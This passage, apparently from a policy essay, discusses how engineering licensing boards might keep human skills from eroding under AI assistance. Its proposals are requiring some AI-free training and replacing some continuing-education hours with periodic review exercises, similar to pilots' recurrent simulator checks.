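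Boards could also require applicants to show that they did part of their four years' work without AI. Every firm would then bear the same training cost, making it harder for one firm to leave training to others. The requirement would be difficult to verify because a supervisor may not know whether a junior used a chatbot at home. Judging applicants by their drawings would not help much either. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's results on logic puzzles while using AI overstated how well they then did alone.

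An entry exam cannot show whether an engineer's skills fade later. Airline pilots have to prove their skills in a simulator, usually at least once a year, while American engineers typically keep their licences by attending a set number of hours of continuing education. A licensing board could replace a few of those hours with a short review exercise in the engineer's own field. The board would need exercises for many specialities, and engineers with 30 years' experience would probably resent them, though firms will rely on these engineers most to catch AI's mistakes.
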